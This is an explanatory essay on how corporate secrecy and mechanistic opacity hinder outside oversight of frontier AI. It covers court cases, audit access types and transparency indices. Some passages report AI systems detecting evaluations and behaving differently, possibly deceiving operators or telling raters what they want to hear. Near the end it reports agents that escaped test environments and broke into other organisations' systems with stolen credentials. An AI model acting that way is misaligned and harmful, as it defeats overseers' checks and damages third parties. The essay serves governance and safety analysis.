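# Corporate secrecy and mechanistic opacity as obstacles to overseeing frontier AI

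## Two reasons outsiders cannot check an AI system

Regulators, independent researchers and business customers often cannot check what frontier AI models can do or how they will behave. These models are at or near the highest current level of capability, and their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One obstacle is corporate secrecy, where the developer has the relevant information but withholds it. The other is mechanistic opacity, where nobody has the information because no one, even with full access, can explain or predict a trained network's behaviour from its internals. A law can make a company disclose documents, but overcoming mechanistic opacity would require progress in interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it.

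Oversight means finding out what a system does and how its developer handles it, judging the findings, and having some power to correct what is wrong. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a similar list from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Secrecy and opacity both obstruct observation. The oversight gap is the difference between what an overseer needs to know about a system and what the overseer can establish. For example, a regulator may need to know whether a model would help a stranger attack a power grid, but may be able to establish only that it refused all four hundred times someone asked. Secrecy may account for some of that gap and opacity for the rest.

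### A sentencing score that nobody in court could check

Scholars drew this distinction before today's language models existed, to describe software that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. One of their standard cases is COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included three scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, and all three put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, and Loomis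 appealed partly on the ground that he could not contest a score without seeing how it was calculated.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that he could at least check the inputs, since his report listed 21 questions with their answers (such as twelve previous arrests). It also noted that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. For future cases, it required a written warning to judges that Northpointe had invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.

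The opinion shows how secrecy hampered the proceeding. An expert for the defence testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis contended that the program counted gender as a risk factor, and the state replied that it only compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. Northpointe could easily have settled that dispute. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem", and that counsel had few answers when the justices asked how it worked. The court was partly responsible for its own lack of understanding, because Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy and the court declined without comment.

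What Northpointe kept back was fairly ordinary statistics. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the tool's pretrial scale as a weighted sum of risk factors that comes out of a regression. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula that Northpointe's own documentation gives for the risk of violent reoffending. In slightly tidier notation it reads:

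violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each weight w is a fixed number. The last three inputs are subscales, which the program computes from answers to a questionnaire; COMPAS as a whole draws on 137 variables. Outsiders did not know the weights or how the subscales were calculated. Someone trained in statistics who knew both could have recalculated Loomis's score.

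Without them, even the published formula was hard to verify. Rudin and her co-authors reasoned that if the score fell linearly with age, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would lie on a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, they lay on a curve. The general reoffending score dropped by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. If this is right, the documentation was wrong, and so was part of ProPublica's analysis, which had assumed a straight line when it concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than comparable white ones. Rudin and her co-authors offer the curve as a conjecture, because they had no data for two of the five subscales used to calculate the two scores and only the tool's designers could confirm the answer.

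### Secrecy, illiteracy and the opacity of learning

*The Black Box Society*, by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), gives the fullest account of how companies conceal information. Pasquale distinguishes "real" secrecy, which blocks access with a barrier such as a lock or a password, from legal secrecy, which obliges people who know something to keep it confidential. Companies use a third strategy, obfuscation, when secrecy has already failed. For example, a firm might answer a request for information with 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the result of all three strategies opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

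In calling the problem "remediable," Pasquale assumed that somebody behind the barrier understood what was hidden, or could. He thought in 2015 that complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies, because Google's search engineers were at least working on a closed system, their own company's copies of the web. He recognized that disclosure could fail. Financiers had responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complicated, and he wanted regulators to limit the complexity when that happened. But people had designed that complexity and could undo it.

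In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information and society, distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people, including judges, cannot read code. The third arises from machine learning itself, because a program adjusts a very large number of quantities together and the result does not match the way people reason. Her example of the third was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Anyone could inspect all of it, but it did not break the task into steps a person would recognise, such as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

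In *Loomis*, the weights were secret and the justices would have needed help to read them, so the case involved the first two forms but hardly any of the third. Large language models involve far more of the third form, and commentators disagree about how much that changes. Rost argues that forced disclosure could have dealt with COMPAS, but that even full access to weights and training logs does not resolve the problem for frontier models, partly because recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

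The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone leans the other way in his June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. He grants that engineers often cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output, but insists that "hard to explain fully" is different from "impossible to scrutinise at all". His example is nH Predict, an AI tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The company had both figures, and interpreting them together does not require understanding the algorithm.

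These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Records can show how often a system has failed and whom the failures hurt. They are much weaker evidence about what it will do in new circumstances, which is much of what people want to know about a frontier model. Rost's claim also rests on limited evidence. One person rated six governance arrangements, and the most capable systems in the sample also had the weakest institutions around them, so the sample cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the trouble. Rost says that a highly capable system whose opacity turned out to be proprietary would count against his claim.

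### How a language model gets its rules

Mechanistic opacity comes from the way developers make these models. A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. It has billions of weights or more, which are the constants in those operations. Before training, the weights are random and the model outputs gibberish.

The developer then assembles a huge body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program shows the network a stretch of tokens, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program compares this with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, the loss:

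L = −ln p(actual next token)

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. If it gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Calculus shows, for each weight separately, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use other objectives. The developer may train the network on sample answers, and then let it generate answers of its own, which human raters, another model or an automatic test will score, with further adjustments that make high-scoring answers more likely.

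Developers select the text, design the network, choose the scoring method and decide when to stop training, but no one writes down the rule the finished network will use to tell a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one. Training keeps whatever weights reduced the loss or raised the score, and different internal procedures can earn the same score. For example, if raters reward answers they find convincing, a network can score well with a procedure that finds the true answer or with one that predicts what the rater would like to hear. When both procedures produce the same answer, they receive the same score.

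In the COMPAS formula, each weight applies to a named factor, so w₂ is the importance of age at first arrest. A single weight in a language model has no label and usually no meaning by itself. The developer can print every weight and still be unable to say which procedure the network learned.

### What a frontier developer holds

The developer is still far better placed than anyone else to check its system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, treats the model's owner as the typical investigator with full access, and an outside regulator who arrives after the incident as the typical investigator who can see only inputs and outputs. The owner's resources fall into seven categories, and the two obstacles affect some more than others.

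| What the developer holds | Is it secret? | Is it hard to understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, except for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download | Yes. Nobody can read a network's behaviour off its weights in any general way |
| Training data | Usually | Not document by document. The volume is enormous, and the effect of a given document on behaviour is hard to trace |
| Training methods (code, settings, scoring rules, instructions to raters) | Mostly | Not for specialists, though they cannot fully predict what a method will produce |
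| Evaluation results | In part; developers choose what to publish | No, if the test conditions come with them |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) | Often; some developers show users only a summary | Easy to read, but the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer |
| Usage logs | Yes, partly to protect users' privacy | No, apart from their volume |
| Unreleased models | Yes, sometimes including the fact that they exist | Yes, for the same reason as any other weights |

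Secrecy is the main barrier to checking training data, training methods, evaluation results and usage logs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite researchers who examined widely used public training sets and, without having to understand any network, found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information about evaluations rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. They add that some details should stay confidential and that many need an expert to interpret them, which is the barrier Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Secrecy about unreleased models matters too because, as they note, a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

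If we simply count items, then, much of the oversight gap seems to come from corporate secrecy like Northpointe's, which fits poorly with Rost's hypothesis. But some items matter more than others. The developer's files may contain no document that shows whether a model would deceive its operators in an untested situation. Any evidence would be in the model's weights, which are both secret and hard to interpret.

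### Four kinds of access

An overseer's ability to check an AI system depends on which of these things the developer or the law lets an evaluator access. Casper et al. divide access into types whose names are now common in the field.

Black-box access only lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The evaluator can run a set of test questions or manually try to get the model to give dangerous instructions. These tests can prove that a fault exists, but finding none proves little because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

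Grey-box access gives an evaluator some information beyond the model's outputs, such as its reasoning trace or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. From the probabilities, an evaluator can see that a model that has just refused a request was close to complying. Discovering this by sampling might take thousands of attempts. The boundaries of the category are loose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reasoning traces among the things black-box evaluators sometimes get, and *AI Forensics* uses the term grey-box for the access of a business that runs someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights.

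White-box access is permission to inspect and run experiments on a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. An evaluator can briefly retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that earlier training suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues describe another use, which is testing whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which the model does not do this. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell whether the user has claimed to be a conservative or a liberal. If no probe can find that information in the network, that is stronger evidence that the model is not acting on it. Evaluators can run all these experiments through an interface that prevents copying, so the weights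 do not have to leave the company.

Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model: training data, documents, logs, internal evaluations and staff. An evaluator who learns that the human raters all came from one narrow group knows which biases to test for first.

Of these four kinds of access, outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, rather than a higher or lower level of the same thing. In the scheme that Casper and his co-authors set out, white-box access does not let an evaluator assess the training data or the developer's methods, and an evaluator who has only documents cannot experiment on the network. Both kinds of access reduce secrecy, but the larger potential benefit of white-box access depends on interpretability, because an evaluator who can see every activation still needs a way to make sense of them. Time also limits what evaluators can do with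 either kind. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension of access, and report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

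## Arguments about which obstacle matters more

How much any of these kinds of access could achieve depends on how much of the oversight gap comes from secrecy. A short sum separates secrecy's share from the rest. Suppose an overseer could list every question about a model that matters for its safety. Let T be the number of questions on the list, D the number the developer can answer and P the number the public can answer. If the public knows nothing that the developer doesn't, then

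T − P = (D − P) + (T − D)

The oversight gap consists of questions that only the developer has answers to and questions that nobody has answers to. The first group results from corporate secrecy, and giving outsiders access can reduce it. Mechanistic opacity explains many of the questions in the second group, which interpretability can reduce, but a developer may also lack an answer because it never ran the test.

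In a hypothetical case, the public can answer 10 of 100 questions and the developer can answer 50. Of the 90 answers the public lacks, the developer withholds 40 and nobody has the other 50. Suppose also that successful interpretability research would let the developer answer 30 of those 50.

| Invented example | Public can answer (P) | Developer can answer (D) | Withheld (D − P) | Nobody knows (T − D) | Gap |
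|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Access alone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Interpretability, kept in-house | 10 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Access and interpretability | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Outsiders learn nothing from interpretability findings that the developer keeps in-house. When the developer finds thirty previously unknown answers and withholds them, the number missing because of secrecy rises from 40 to 70. So the better developers understand their models, the more information their secrecy keeps from everyone else.

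### Where the sum fails

The sum assumes that the developer knows everything the public knows. Outsiders sometimes discover things first, as when researchers found child-abuse content in popular training sets after others had overlooked it. If the developer in the example did not know 2 of the public's 10 answers, it would be withholding 42 answers and nobody would have the other 48, so the gap would still be 90. But outsiders with access might answer questions the developer had never thought to ask, so access can also reduce T − D.

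The sum also treats the two remedies as separate, when each may depend on the other. Let k be the share of the questions that someone with all the developer's materials could answer, and a the share of those answers that reach the public. Then

P = a × k × T

At the start, k is 0.5 and a is 0.2, so P, the number of answers the public has, is 10. Full access alone raises a to 1 and P to 50. Interpretability alone raises k to 0.8 and P to 16, assuming the company also publishes a fifth of its new findings. Both together raise P to 80, a gain of 70, which is more than the sum of the separate gains of 40 and 6.

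Apollo Research (2026) gives a practical reason to expect this kind of dependence. A model that can deceive and can tell a test from real use might look harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. The organisation concludes that external evaluators need white-box access. It does such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound. Interpretability methods make white-box access more useful, but evaluators can use them only if they have that access.

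Counting also gives every question the same weight. If a question nobody can answer matters three times as much as one whose answer is withheld, the 40 withheld answers count for 40 and the 50 unknown ones for 150. Much of the dispute over which obstacle matters more is about these weights.

### Rost's six forms of opacity

Rost gives the most weight to opacity that disclosure cannot remove. The argument is based on a typology that extends Burrell's three forms of opacity from algorithms to the institutions that govern them.

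| Form | Where the difficulty comes from | Example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information that overseers could understand | COMPAS | Yes |
| Complexity | There is more material than the overseer can review | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with over 1,250 authorised AI medical devices | Partly. Reviewers can set priorities, but whatever they skip stays unreviewed |
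| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications, with little democratic control | The EU AI Act | Partly, if the standards bodies work in the open |
| Epistemic | No method exists for verifying the thing in question | Proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
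| Self-referential | A company sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results | Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | No |

Rost separates the epistemic form from the adversarial form at the point where the governed party starts adapting to disclosure. A sentencing formula gives the same score whether or not anyone is auditing it, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a company that writes its own tests can rewrite them. On this view, disclosure after that point gives overseers only information that the governed party has already shaped.

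The boundary is oddly placed, because it puts the epistemic form among the problems that disclosure is supposed to solve, while Rost says that disclosure doesn't solve it. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to verify that a capability is absent, even if the model makes no attempt to mislead them. If a model refuses 400 dangerous requests in a row, as in the earlier example, and each request had the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^400, which falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about 0.75 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with up to roughly 7,500 successes per million similar requests, and it sets no limit for requests of a different kind.

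The self-referential form also seems out of place among the problems that disclosure cannot solve. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) similarly describe how the companies that create and sell AI play a leading part in designing its evaluations, which are then used for marketing and governance. But a law that appointed an outside examiner could change this without anyone learning more about how networks work. Rost nearly concedes this by classing the lack of outside correction as something that mandatory regulation could repair. In the terms of the sum, a company that marks its own work mostly adds to D − P. Of the forms that would remain after disclosure, then, only the epistemic and adversarial ones come from the technology.

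### Six cases and a confound

Rost drew the typology from a study of six existing arrangements and offers it as a hypothesis for others to test. The study rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory:

- legitimacy, meaning that the people affected could accept the public reasons for a decision
- accountability
- corrigibility, meaning that someone outside can correct or stop the system
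- non-domination, meaning that affected people can challenge decisions
- subsidiarity, meaning that authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well
- resilience under stress

Algorithmic sentencing was strained or failing on three of the six, the FDA on one, the EU AI Act on three, the UK AI Security Institute on four, and voluntary commitments on all six. The IAEA was strained on two, but Rost leaves it out of the comparison because it governs nuclear material.

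That order runs from the least capable AI systems to the most capable, and the trouble increases towards the end, though not steadily. The FDA oversees more sophisticated technology than the sentencing courts and has far fewer problems, probably because it has statutory authority and can order recalls. Without the voluntary commitments, the scores are 3, 1, 3 and 4, and Rost accepts that four such cases would not support even a hypothesis. Ordering the cases by the institution's age would fit about as well, since the FDA has regulated since 1906 and the voluntary commitments began in 2023. The ratings therefore can't show whether opaque technology or weak institutions caused the trouble.

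Rost proposes a comparison that would at least separate capability from adaptation. A protein-folding program is highly capable but does not react to being overseen, so disclosure should be enough to govern it, while a less capable system that responds strategically should be harder to govern. In the ratings, corrigibility seemed to depend more on the design of the institution than on the capability of the AI, probably because a regulator can order a company to switch a system off without understanding how it works. This is somewhat encouraging for regulators, since they can act before T − D reaches zero.

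### The case that opacity is usually chosen

The opposing argument is based on incentives. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat anyone who builds or operates a decision system as an agent of the public, and warn that agents can use secrecy to hide choices that benefit themselves. An operator may say that its method is a trade secret, or that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this is sometimes true, but argue that the operator should not be the one to decide. They propose looking first at the system's errors. If the errors fall much harder on one social group, or run mostly in one direction (wrongly refusing claims, say), the law should presume in favour of more disclosure and leave the operator to argue against it. They consider technical opacity "often overstated" and extend their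 argument to language models and AI agents.

The UnitedHealth litigation shows what such disclosure can uncover. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of its internal AI review board, but did not order it to publish source code. Reporters at the health news outlet STAT had already found, as Cofone recounts, that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length that nH Predict forecast. Such a target makes the forecast almost a rule. Studying the algorithm would not have revealed the target, because it was not part of the code.

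Frontier developers have practices of this kind too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists risks that depend on the company around the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

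These incidents suggest that some of the most important questions about AI systems can be answered. For example, a developer may be able to tell from its logs whether a model broke out of its test environment last month. It is harder to predict whether the next model will do the same, and the logs can help with that only indirectly.

### Explanation in place of disclosure

Some legal scholars who study the EU call secrecy the "dark side" of transparency, and worry that AI companies will offer explanations instead of disclosure. Transparency in its older sense lets outsiders see the documents. A company that only explains its system chooses what to include and keeps the original material closed. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, for example, it argued that transparency meant presenting information in a form the public could understand, and it resisted giving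 access to the raw documents.

A company can choose which explanation of its neural network to give, because different techniques can identify different factors as decisive for the same decision. One common technique is to fit a second, simpler model to the network's behaviour and present that model as the explanation. Cynthia Rudin has argued that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can rig an explanation to hide bias from an auditor. The draft EU AI Act required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret their output, but in most cases it let providers decide what was sufficient.

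Interpretability research is less open to the complaint about faithfulness, since it examines the network's own weights and activations rather than an imitation of the network. The complaint about control still applies. If a developer published a reassuring account of what goes on inside its model but withheld the weights, outsiders could not check the account by repeating the analysis or looking for what it had left out.

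This objection means that a promise to explain a model later is a poor reason for refusing to disclose records now, though interpretability may still be a good investment.

### Access is not yet evidence

An evaluator can have full access to a company's systems and still establish very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after leading developers committed to admitting outside evaluators, addresses how to make sure the results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters for any tally that assumes a question is settled as soon as an outsider can see the relevant material.

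*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers judge whether a result supports a claim by comparing what is claimed with what was tested. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. The same check works for an evaluator with white-box access. Suppose she runs a probe on a model's activations during a thousand test conversations, finds no sign of lying, and reports that the model is honest. Her claim is much broader than her test, which covered only whether the probe detects lying in those thousand conversations.

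The terms of access matter as well. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to use evaluators they do not own and have no other significant business with, and asks that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks evaluators to publish their methods and what access they had, so that readers can judge how much the findings show. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators need some secrecy of their own, because a developer that can read an evaluator's test questions could train its model on them, and the model's next score would mean very little.

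If only 60 per cent of the newly opened questions produced trustworthy evidence (another invented figure), access alone would raise the public's total from 10 answers to 34 rather than 50. This weakens the case for access as a complete remedy, but it gives little support for keeping the records closed, because an evaluator without access would still have only the original 10 answers.

### What carries over from government algorithms

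The incentive to hide unflattering results applies almost unchanged to frontier AI. Plain records are also about as useful, because test results, incident logs and internal policies are as readable at an AI company as at an insurer. Several other features of the government case apply poorly to frontier AI.

Public bodies are subject to laws that don't apply to most companies. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law on procurement and on measuring government performance already provides the authority to evaluate AI systems rigorously. Freedom-of-information law can also force a government to release documents. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records about the secret framework under which the US government assesses frontier models, though the records revealed very little of it.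 A freedom-of-information request covers only the government's files, not the developer's. Procurement rules give the government some leverage over a model it buys, but none over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Error rates are also harder to define for a general-purpose model. nH Predict made one kind of forecast about identifiable patients, and an appeal could show that a denial was wrong. A general-purpose model writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software, often for people who never report the outcome. Its developer can compile error rates for particular tasks, but there may be no past cases of a rare disaster to count.

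A frontier AI developer is accountable to the public, but it is also trying to supervise a system that it does not fully understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a simpler case, in which a regulator oversees an agent who chooses a prediction algorithm. In one example, a lender's risk model understates credit risk so that the lender can take on more debt. The regulator has to work out whether a complicated algorithm serves the regulator's purpose or the lender's. A frontier developer does not choose its model's internal rules in that sense, because training produces them. Disclosure can expose a developer that misleads the public, but it cannot reveal faults that the developer has not found.

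The usual defences of secrecy are also stronger for frontier models. Cofone accepts that trade-secret claims are often legitimate in competitive consumer markets, and frontier developers sell into such markets. He is more sceptical that disclosure invites gaming. Gaming is a real danger only if people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and don't genuinely improve by doing so. A borrower who raises a credit score by paying bills on time has become a better borrower, so the third condition fails. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards can reword a request with little effort and has improved nothing, so all three conditions hold. In its 2024 report *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration lists damage to misuse controls among the risks of outside access. The agency adds that developers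 can reduce this risk by having researchers work through a controlled interface. The security argument is therefore a reason to limit who sees the details of a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator.

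## Surveys of what developers withhold, and their reasons

Researchers have tried to measure how much developers withhold by reviewing what they publish. The longest-running attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include all frontier language models.) The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company makes public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), revised the questions and scored 13 companies.

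Each indicator is worth one point. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much energy it used in the final training run, and another is whether it releases the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. Two people then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus.

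| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Where disclosure was weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, methods, cost | Training data and computing power |
| Model | 30 | Design, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | Six companies scored nothing on information about the model itself. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions |
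| Downstream | 36 | Use, social impact, monitoring, usage rules, accountability | Usage data and economic impact |

The average score was 41 out of 100, but the companies differed widely.

| Companies | Group average | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 | IBM and Writer rose; AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 | Amazon −2, Anthropic −5, Google −6, OpenAI −14, Meta −29; the other two were new |
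| Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 | Mistral −37; the other two were new |

Most of the 100 indicators concern things a developer knows or could find out without any progress in interpretability, so k in the earlier formula is close to 1 for this list. The scores are therefore a rough estimate of a, the share of a developer's answers that reaches the public. That share is a little over a third for the middle group of companies, which includes most of the leading frontier developers. It might be quite different for questions chosen for their importance to safety, because the index gives the water a company used in training the same weight as the results of its risk evaluations.

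### Whether disclosure is getting worse

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method, because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36, making some of them stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

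Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part, with 74 per cent of those approached submitting a report in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The largest developers probably disclose less than they did in 2024, but because the index itself changed, its scores can't show how much less. The 2025 scores also describe models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which developers have since replaced.

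### What a point is worth

A company earns a point by disclosing something, and the researchers do not test whether it is true, so publishing a flawed risk evaluation would earn the same score as publishing a sound one. A company can also earn a point without disclosing the information. The researchers generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. They also award it if the company says it lacks the information and names the firm that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used.

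The scores of companies that did not report on themselves also depend on how well the researchers searched. An AI agent that searched alongside them found relevant information they had not found on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 4 to 16. The researchers combined the two sets of findings, which may still be incomplete.

ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an earlier survey by a US policy group, shows how much such rankings depend on the model and the questions. It rated seven models from 2024 on 21 measures. Meta's Llama 3.2 came first with 88.9 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 1.5 second with 62.5, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.7 and xAI's Grok-2 scored 19.4. ARI suggested that established technology companies were more open than start-ups, but in the 2025 index Meta scored below OpenAI. Points for documentation also mean less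 once a company has changed the model, because, as ARI points out, documents go out of date. Anthropic, for example, updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published much better test results without explaining what had changed, and many developers called the new version Claude 3.6 to tell the two apart.

A company could also get a perfect score even if its model were completely opaque mechanistically, because none of the indicators requires it to explain why the model behaves as it does. The index therefore measures only one of the two obstacles, corporate secrecy.

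### Models used only inside companies

The index scores each company on a flagship model, so a more capable model that the company uses only in-house does not affect the score. A few indicators are related, such as the computing power spent on research and development or a roadmap of forthcoming models, but none covers what an unreleased model can do or what work the company gives it.

According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release, though the commentary gives no measured durations. In August 2025, when it was published, OpenAI was still months from releasing a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Developers use some of this time for safety testing, which is a good reason to wait, but they also use the models in their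 own work. Google already generated over a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal assistant trained on company data. The commentary raises the possibility that companies will never release some important systems, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product.

During those months, outsiders may not know that the model exists, what it can do, which company systems it can reach, or how well the company guards it. They sometimes find out by accident. According to AI Frontiers, in July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. The number doesn't show how many were capable or very different from one another, but it suggests that a survey of one flagship model per company may cover little of what companies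 have. An outside evaluation just before release can also come after months of internal use.

Companies can withhold details even after they admit to an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In August Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI to ask about this and other incidents and to request the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs and had instead referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and assessments by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI did answer part of his request, and Casar thought the reply revealed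 serious security errors, but his office could not check the company's account against the logs.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Competition is the reason that applies most widely. ARI thinks that developers guard technical details mainly because their commercial advantage depends on them. That is plausible for training methods and model designs, which a rival could copy, but less so for safety results and incident records. Disclosing those could drive customers away, but would rarely help a rival build a better model. One company told the index researchers that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that such firms earned about five times as many upstream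 points as the others. The top three are not leading frontier developers, though, so they may have less to lose.

The 2024 reports are better evidence that competition explains only part of the secrecy. Every company that the researchers had also assessed in 2023 published something new when asked, often about its computing power or use of human labour. Companies are unlikely to have volunteered information they considered commercially vital. They had probably left some of this information unpublished without deciding to keep it secret.

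Theft and misuse are strong reasons to protect a model's weights, since anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. AI Frontiers put the cost of a leading training run at almost $1 billion, and noted that in 2023 a hacker gained access to OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. The risk of theft also justifies secrecy about the details of a company's defences, but not about how strong they are. Google, for instance, has said that its security for Gemini 2.5 aligned with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A regulator can assess that statement, and it is of little use to a thief.

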